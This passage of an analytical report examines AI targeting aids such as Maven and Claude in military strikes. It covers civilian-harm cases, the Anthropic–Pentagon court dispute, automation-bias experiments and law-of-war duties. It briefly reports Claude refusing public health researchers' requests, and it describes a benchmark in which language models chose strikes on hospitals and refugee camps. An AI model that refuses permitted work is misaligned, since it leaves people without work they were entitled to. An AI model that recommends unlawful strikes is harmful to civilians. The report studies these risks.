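These accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. If an analyst asks for every missile battery within range, most important first, the answer to that simple query is a ranked target list. A summary can matter just as much, because an officer who reads only one page about a building knows only what the model included. If the model leaves out a two-year-old report of children at the site as minor, the officer still makes the decision, as the Pentagon insists, but without the fact that should have prevented the strike.

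Khlaaf describes one such error, in which a language model put people on a targeting list by confusing an Arabic word for "payment" with "payload". Someone caught the mistake, but she doubts that staff under time pressure will always check.

Anthropic does not have the prompts and answers that would establish what Claude did. The version the Pentagon used gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores either, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon or Palantir would have any useful log.

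### Speed and accuracy

The published figures for Maven's speed measure different things:

| Claim | Who and when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people did targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq | XVIII Airborne Corps, 2022 | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| 1,000 targeting decisions an hour | Whitworth, 2025 | Airwars |
| 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stanley's sworn declaration on Iran, 2026 | Task & Purpose |
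| Over 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | White House on Iran, April 2026 | Klare |
| Planning for 1,000 strikes in a day cut from 50 people and two weeks to one person and four hours | Sankar, October 2026 | Clubic |

The figure of 20 people is the best supported, because researchers from Georgetown University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied the corps' use of the system in 2024. But it doesn't measure mistakes. A team one hundredth of the size could be working just as carefully with better tools, or it could be checking less.

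Whitworth's thousand decisions include targets that staff dismiss, so not all of them lead to strikes. Twenty people sharing those decisions would each have 72 seconds per decision. Sankar's figure leaves the planner about 14 seconds per strike, less than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer reported spending on each name from Lavender. The comparison is unfair if other staff had already validated those thousand targets, as they should have. But the planner clearly has no time in the four hours to find out whether a building has changed hands.

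In Iran, the first four days averaged 500 targets a day, far above the vetting pace in the Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards. The agencies probably didn't need to vet that quickly, because a military planning for war with Iran prepares many of its targets years ahead. In that case, Maven helps staff use the old files faster, and it matters a great deal how recently someone checked them.

The accuracy figures are poorer. In a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, human analysts correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the detectors, and that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Newer models may well do better. None of these percentages comes with a count of false positives, so they don't show how many of the objects Maven marks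 as tanks are really tanks. They also cover only what a camera can see, and even a perfect detector couldn't identify who is sitting in a van.

### Barisha: a correct detection

In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, at Barisha in north-western Syria, and had pointed most of their surveillance at it. About 300 metres away, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were driving their friend Barakat home from their work at an olive press. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected their vehicle after the people watching had missed it, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both Qurmos, and Barakat lost his right arm.

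If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that the commander needed to know about in the middle of a dangerous raid. The case would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy. The error came in the next step, when someone decided that the vehicle was hostile. But the software still contributed to the deaths, because without the alert the men might have driven past.

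The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, with Manson's book, so for seven years anyone looking into the attack examined a human decision without knowing what had prompted it.

### Somalia: more strikes, looser rules and new software

Shabibi focuses mainly on Somalia, where Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. The study was published in November 2026 with Airwars, and in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). It finds that civilian harm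 increased when the military introduced Maven, and that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The second finding is much better supported than the claim that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret which strikes its algorithms supported, so outside researchers can compare time periods but can't compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't. Two other things had also changed in Somalia shortly before.

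The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 in Trump's first four, an increase from six a year to about 55. Civilian deaths would have risen roughly ninefold if each strike had stayed as dangerous as before, and the looser rule probably made each one more dangerous.

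One strike from this period shows how hard the causes are to separate. In 2018 an American task force killed a woman and a child after mistaking them for an adult man. The Intercept (2023) obtained the Pentagon's investigation, which found that the team had followed standard procedures. The strike came after Maven's arrival and under the loosened rules, but the published findings do not attribute the deaths to either.

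The data is also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the United States accepts five deaths, so few that the official record could hardly show a trend in either direction. The higher count is uncertain because several forces operate in the country, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that researchers may attribute another force's strike to the Americans.

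A fairer test would compare deaths per strike from March to December 2017, when the new rules applied without Maven, with deaths per strike in the following year. Even that test would cover only a few dozen strikes. The military could run a far better one, since it should know which strikes used the software.

### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi: a strike nobody could trace

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said.

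One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night. Airwars, working with The Independent, identified him and obtained a letter of condolence, signed by the Air Force's chief of staff in January 2025, that did not explain the strike. His brother Anmar, a nurse, says the family received no apology or compensation from the American military.

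If Maven helped find the car, this would be the first time any military had admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. When the reporters asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson replied that a comprehensive investigation had found no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The command then added, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

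Both statements can be true only if staff could have used AI without leaving a trace that investigators would find. That is plausible, because Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, and none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, CENTCOM also said that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the estimate of collateral damage, and that the force had followed its rules of engagement. That may also be true, since a strike on a properly vetted target can still kill someone standing beside it. But if nobody recorded whether a detector first flagged the car, nobody can count the detector's mistakes, and the developers can't correct them.

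In 2025, Whitworth said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with it. For this remedy to work, the label would have to stay attached when an analyst copies the coordinates into a target folder and when a planner condenses the folder into a brief.

### Google leaves, and Anthropic sets two limits

Pressure on Maven's suppliers has come first from their own staff. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, quotes a letter in which more than 3,000 Google employees told their chief executive that the company should not be in the business of war. The protest led Google to withdraw in 2018 and perhaps slowed Maven for a while, but the Pentagon found a willing replacement. By October 2026, according to Sankar, the department was using Google's models, among others.

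Anthropic tried to stay in the programme and restrict it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

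Neither limit covers the use described above. If an analyst asks Claude for a list of likely missile sites and passes it to a commander who approves the strikes, that is not autonomous warfare as long as the commander really decides. So the most public dispute so far over a supplier's control of military AI barely addressed ordinary target nomination.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, and on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered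 every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon argues that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also argued that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Commanders have good reason to worry that software could stop working while their troops are in the air.

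Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch Claude off and that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two courts, two laws

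Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the District Court in California struck down one of them, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

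On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that this broader law does not require the government to show bad intent. It was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old version for ever. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions.

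The courts drew different conclusions from a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court treated the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail when the military needed it, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

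The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands because the government needed to win only once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that rely on Anthropic's models for government work face legal risk and disruption. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief arguing that Hegseth had reached his conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels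 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Michael has kept to his hard position. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those bans would be much broader than the two limits in the California court's findings, and he may have meant earlier or commercial terms.

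### Replacing the model

Hegseth had allowed six months for removing Claude, but the Pentagon took longer. The BBC's sources said staff were still using it for intelligence work and operations against Iran until about the beginning of October 2026. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown analyst and former Pentagon official, took the delay as proof that such a model is hard to remove once it is part of a larger system. Later that month, Sankar said the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations, as Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Sankar had a commercial interest in saying this, because Palantir sells its platform partly on the promise that customers can change models.

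According to Sankar, the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so customers can run it on their own computers. This addresses Michael's complaint, because no supplier can alter or withdraw a model that the Pentagon already holds. It also makes the supplier even less likely to learn what the military does with the model.

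A new model makes different mistakes, so even if testers found that Claude handled Arabic intercepts well, someone has to repeat the tests on its successor during a war. An investigator looking at a strike from September 2026 would also need to know which model wrote the summary that day.

### What the law leaves suppliers to answer for

Suppliers answer mainly to their customer. If Palantir's platform fails to perform as promised, the Pentagon can use the remedies in the contract or decline to renew it. The Pentagon has much less reason to complain if the software works as ordered and helps to kill the wrong person.

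A usage policy gives the supplier rights, so Anthropic could have accused the Pentagon of breaking the agreement if it had used Claude for autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not directly see how the military used its model and had no technical means of stopping it, so the California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Microsoft could at least see from its business records how much storage Unit 8200 was using, while Anthropic would have had to wait for a leak or an admission to learn of a breach. Since the September ruling, a supplier must either stop insisting on its terms or risk exclusion from all Pentagon work. Henderson wrote that Anthropic's presumed replacement would face exactly this choice.

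Al-Rawi's family has no rights under either kind of agreement. They would have to sue for negligence or a defective product, and American law protects military suppliers in two ways.

One is the government-contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and the co-pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and that water pressure had held it shut. The court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

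1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that the government weighed safety against military needs, and a jury should not punish the company for the government's choice. This works well for a hatch that the company designed and the government approved, but it is harder to apply to a learned model. A contract might ask for a detector that finds 90% of vehicles in drone video and leave the training data and the detection threshold to the developer. If the model then mistakes farm lorries for launchers because its training data showed only desert bases, the supplier would struggle to show that the government had approved the feature that failed. The supplier's position would be stronger if officials had chosen the threshold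 and accepted a known error rate.

The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose weaknesses. Amodei's emails about Claude's failure modes would help show that Anthropic had warned its customer. A company that sells the same capability without a warning takes a greater legal risk, at least in theory.

The other protection applies to combat. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and the companies that helped build Aegis, the ship's air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. American law bars suits against the government over combat in wartime. The court reasoned that nobody owes a duty of care to people the military attacks, and that letting the families sue the manufacturers would bring that duty back. Aegis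 was also an early decision support system of a sort, and its software could engage incoming aircraft automatically if its operators switched that function on.

Later courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends, especially when a contractor departs from the military's instructions. But a family suing over a Maven-assisted strike would probably lose, however badly the software had performed. The family would also have to prove that the software was involved, and CENTCOM says it can't tell whether it was in al-Rawi's case.

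Suppliers can still be pressed to explain themselves in public, but they have explained little. When asked about the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said he thought human error was likely and referred to the military's unfinished report. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part.

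## What experiments show about the recommending model and the person who approves

The Pentagon and the Israeli military answer criticism of their software by saying that a person makes the final decision. That person is a safeguard only if they reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The main reason to doubt that they do is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. Researchers have measured both in experiments, but rarely with people who approve military targets.

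### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people decided whether to fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. Participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

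| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot disagreed in only half of the rounds, so accuracy across all rounds in the laboratory fell less sharply, from 72% to about 63%. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, and their confidence in the decision whether to kill rose by about 16 points out of 100, even though the robot's agreement was random and gave no evidence that they were right.

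Participants were more likely to change a wrong first answer than a right one, and more reluctant to abandon a civilian identification than an enemy one. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers 67.9% of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. How competent they thought the robot was did matter, and the online group rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

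Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. It was also a memory test in which participants could not check their answers, so deferring to the robot was fairly reasonable for anyone who believed it had a better memory. The results are therefore a poor guide to how analysts behave when they can open the file, but are more relevant to reviewers who see only a name and a score.

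### Nine countries and the effect of experience

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds, respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

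Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time. With advice from the algorithm, the predicted chance of switching answers was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them trust the algorithm more than no course would.

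That is a guess, because the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. The far end of the curve also rests on only 25 of the 9,000 people, those who answered both questions about AI correctly. About half of the advice was correct, so switching was often right. The curve therefore measures how much people rely on an algorithm, and only partly how often it misleads them.

### Cadets and serving officers

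Few published experiments test how military staff respond to recommendations that are sometimes wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, but they tested students. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

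In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9% of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

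Those figures understate the problem because they include people who had already made the algorithm's mistake and so had no correct answer to change. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon roughly one correct answer in nine and the civilians one in three.

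Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. Their counts cast doubt on this. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and 44% of rounds came with algorithmic advice, which makes about 520 easier rounds with such advice. The study counts 516 cases, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm already agreed on the right answer, and to treat not switching as rejecting the advice. If so, the 45% figure doesn't measure how often cadets refused good advice.

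Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be one outside the experiment if the testing was sound, but in the experiment the "well-tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Good results from tests in conditions unlike those where a system is used could make a careful officer less cautious in the same way.

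The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the study cannot establish that, because the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were volunteers who were better at the task to begin with. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The evidence on serving officers mostly concerns what they say about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems whose precision, autonomy, expected casualties and other features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous.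 These preferences are sensible, but the officers did not have to accept or reject any recommendations.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral decisions, also found that participants were wary of a robot adviser. They often questioned its moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. But people can doubt a machine and still do what it recommends. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory, participants who deferred to the robot rated their confidence in the final answer at only 48 out of 100.

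### Language models as the recommender

What the software proposes affects how much a reviewer has to catch. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations for 14 turns and could choose three actions per nation each turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of those actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as a power plant, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

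He mainly scored the rule of distinction, counting any strike on a civilian target as a breach. He counted dual-use strikes separately because their legality depends on proportionality and precautions, which the benchmark did not assess. He also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on three past attacks.

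| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. In a simulation of up to 252 choices, a program choosing at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes. But the menu stated that the hospital was civilian, so a competent legal adviser would expect no civilian strikes. The models' choices also got worse as the war went on, with expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A single-question test would have missed this increase.

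Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because about half the options on the menu were strikes, and that he had no human players for comparison. The models also played governments, whereas a model in a targeting pipeline would usually assist an analyst. Most importantly, the benchmark correctly identified each target for the models. The American crew at Kunduz did not knowingly choose a hospital, and a model with a perfect score could still recommend striking a hospital that a database wrongly lists as a barracks.

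Other tests he describes cover different risks. Rivera and colleagues (2024) measured how far models escalated a crisis, and Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals. Scale AI, an American data company, tested models' foreign-policy preferences in 400 diplomatic scenarios. COA-GPT (2024) tested how quickly a model could draft battle plans and how well they fitted military doctrine. A model could refuse unlawful orders and still propose an unlawful strike that nobody had ordered.

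OpenAI, Google and Meta have since replaced all three models that Drinkall tested, so his rates should not be applied to their successors. His finding that models differ may stay relevant for longer. Under the same conditions, LLaMA 3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5, the only statistically reliable gap in those counts. A gap that large is a good reason to repeat the tests after a change of model like the Pentagon's.

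### What helps a reviewer catch an error

More time helps only if people have something to check. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, switching rose by about four percentage points. The study can't fully separate the effects of the shorter time and the poorer view. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but they still gave way in most disagreements because it no longer showed the symbol they needed. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each name, which would be too short to read a file, but even an hour would hardly help if the officer had only Lavender's score.

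A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A reviewer would therefore probably gain more from examining the evidence itself, such as by listening to an intercepted call, than from reading an explanation of why the model gave it a high score.

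It seems safer to have reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. All three decision experiments used this order, so none can show how much worse people do when they see the machine's answer first. But Holbrook and colleagues' results show that judging first is not enough protection. If the reviewer's first answer is stored, an investigator can also see whether the machine changed the reviewer's mind. The officers who checked Lavender's names gave no such first answer, because they received a name only after the software had marked it.

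Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals.

The experiments may also overstate how well people catch bad recommendations, because their advisers were wrong about half the time and a deployed model should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who have approved 200 good recommendations in a row have little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

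If reviewers become less careful as a model improves, they can cancel out the improvement. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch six of them, so four get through. Developers then halve the error rate to five in 100, but the reviewers relax and catch only one, so four still get through. An army therefore has to test its reviewers again after it improves the software. Planting test files that contain known errors would also keep errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stop looking for them, provided staff remove the files before anyone plans a strike.

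### Volunteers, trained staff and people working alone

Results from laboratory volunteers may not apply to target analysts. Horowitz and Kahn originally argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military staff, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to do the aircraft task differently. But their later study with Samotin found that cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. A targeting team may therefore not reverse its judgements 58% or 67% of the time, as Holbrook and colleagues' participants did.

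But trained staff, like the officers who used Lavender, also face pressure from superiors that volunteers don't. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decisions and not from an individual's automation bias. They also think the early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to check each target were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. On either account, an investigator would need to know the reviewer's orders before blaming the reviewer's psychology.

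People working alone also make many mistakes. In the nine-country survey, respondents got 53% of the practice rounds right with no time limit, barely better than chance. Real accidents have happened both when crews accepted wrong output and when they rejected correct output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003, with three deaths in total, in which Patriot missile crews relied on faulty automated identification. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected that output and shot the plane down.

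Whether deferring to the machine is a mistake depends on who is more accurate. In these experiments, the machine was right about half the time, so anyone who did better than chance should have ignored it. If it had been right 90% of the time, most participants would have done better by always agreeing with it. The experiments are good evidence that an unreliable machine can badly mislead people, but they don't show that analysts would choose targets more accurately without a machine. An army also can't assume that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Lushenko cites research in which such teams did worse than their more capable member did alone. To find out whether a model improves accuracy, an army would have to test trained analysts alone, the model alone, and analysts using the model on the same cases, with known answers and a realistically small share of errors.

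## What the law requires at each stage

Even careful reviewers will approve some wrong targets, and the law of war does not make every such mistake unlawful. It assigns duties to particular people at particular points. Most of these duties are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that added rules on the conduct of hostilities to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol predates targeting software, so applying its duties to the early stages of the pipeline takes some interpretation.

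| Stage | Duty | Article | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and purchase | Determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful | 36 | The state, through its buyers, testers and lawyers |
| Collection and aggregation | Take constant care to spare civilians | 57(1) | Everyone conducting military operations |
| Classification | Apply the definition of a military objective; in doubt, presume civilian status | 50(1), 52(2), 52(3) | Analysts and planners |
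| Recommendation | Choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Those who plan or decide on the attack |
| Validation | Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide on the attack |
| Approval | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | 57(2)(a)(iii) | Mainly the commander |
| Strike | Cancel or suspend if the target proves not to be military | 57(2)(b) | Anyone able to stop the attack |
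| Afterwards | Act against breaches and pay compensation | 86, 87, 91 | Commanders and the state |

### Rules that bind the United States and Israel as custom

Neither country has joined the Protocol. Both must still follow customary international law, the rules that states observe in practice because they regard them as binding. Both accept that these rules include distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the precautions in Article 57 and the definition of a military objective in Article 52 as custom that binds American forces. Under that definition, an object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's past use as a barracks therefore does not justify attacking it if children now study there.

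The presumption of civilian status is less settled. Under Article 52(3), attackers who doubt whether a school or house is serving a military purpose must presume that it isn't. The Pentagon rejected this rule in its report to Congress on the 1991 Gulf War, arguing that it moved the burden from the defender, who knows what the building is for, to the attacker. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. According to a 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Israel took the narrower position that the presumption applies only when the field commander sees significant doubt.

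Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter standard in a 2006 case on targeted killing. It held that the army needs thoroughly verified information before it attacks a civilian it suspects of taking part in hostilities, and that an independent investigation must follow. Israel would probably argue that members of Hamas's military wing belong to a different legal category, but the army can't know which category a man belongs to until somebody has checked. The officers who used Lavender also said the army had stopped finding out whether junior suspects had died in its strikes.

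### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A company such as Palantir doesn't breach the Protocol if nobody carries out this review, though the buyer may need the company's test results to do it properly.

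Lawyers disagree about whether a decision support system counts as a means or method of warfare. One argument against counting it is that the software itself injures nobody. Weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence attacks, and an army could hardly review each one as a weapon. Civilians would still have legal protection if the software were excluded, because the commander has to verify the target whatever tools the staff used.

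The argument for including targeting software in weapons reviews depends on the word "method", which covers how forces use their weapons. An army that used to build files on a few hundred commanders and now scores a whole population has changed how it fights, even if it drops the same bombs. A review before purchase would also come at the most useful time, since a commander reviewing a file can't retrain the model or find the examples of civilians that its developers lacked.

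A sensible compromise would be to review software whose output routinely becomes a target nomination and exempt general tools such as maps. This would cover Lavender as the officers describe it, and probably the target lists that staff can generate with Maven. But the treaty does not specify which software needs review, and it is disputed whether Article 36 is customary law. The United States has reviewed new weapons since 1974 under its own policy. The ICRC suggested in a 2006 guide that the duty arguably applies to every state, because no state may use an unlawful weapon. Neither the United States nor Israel therefore has a clear legal duty to review its targeting software.

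In a legal review, lawyers will also approve almost anything if they ask only whether somebody could use the system lawfully. They would learn much more by testing the system with the number of reviewers and the time per file that the army plans to use.

### Verification, doubt and proportionality

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes more people than the commander who approves it. When Switzerland joined the Protocol, it declared that these duties applied only to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but withdrew that limit in 2005. A staff officer who assembles a target file is planning an attack in the ordinary sense. It is harder to say the same of a clerk who entered a building in a database two years earlier, when nobody was considering an attack.

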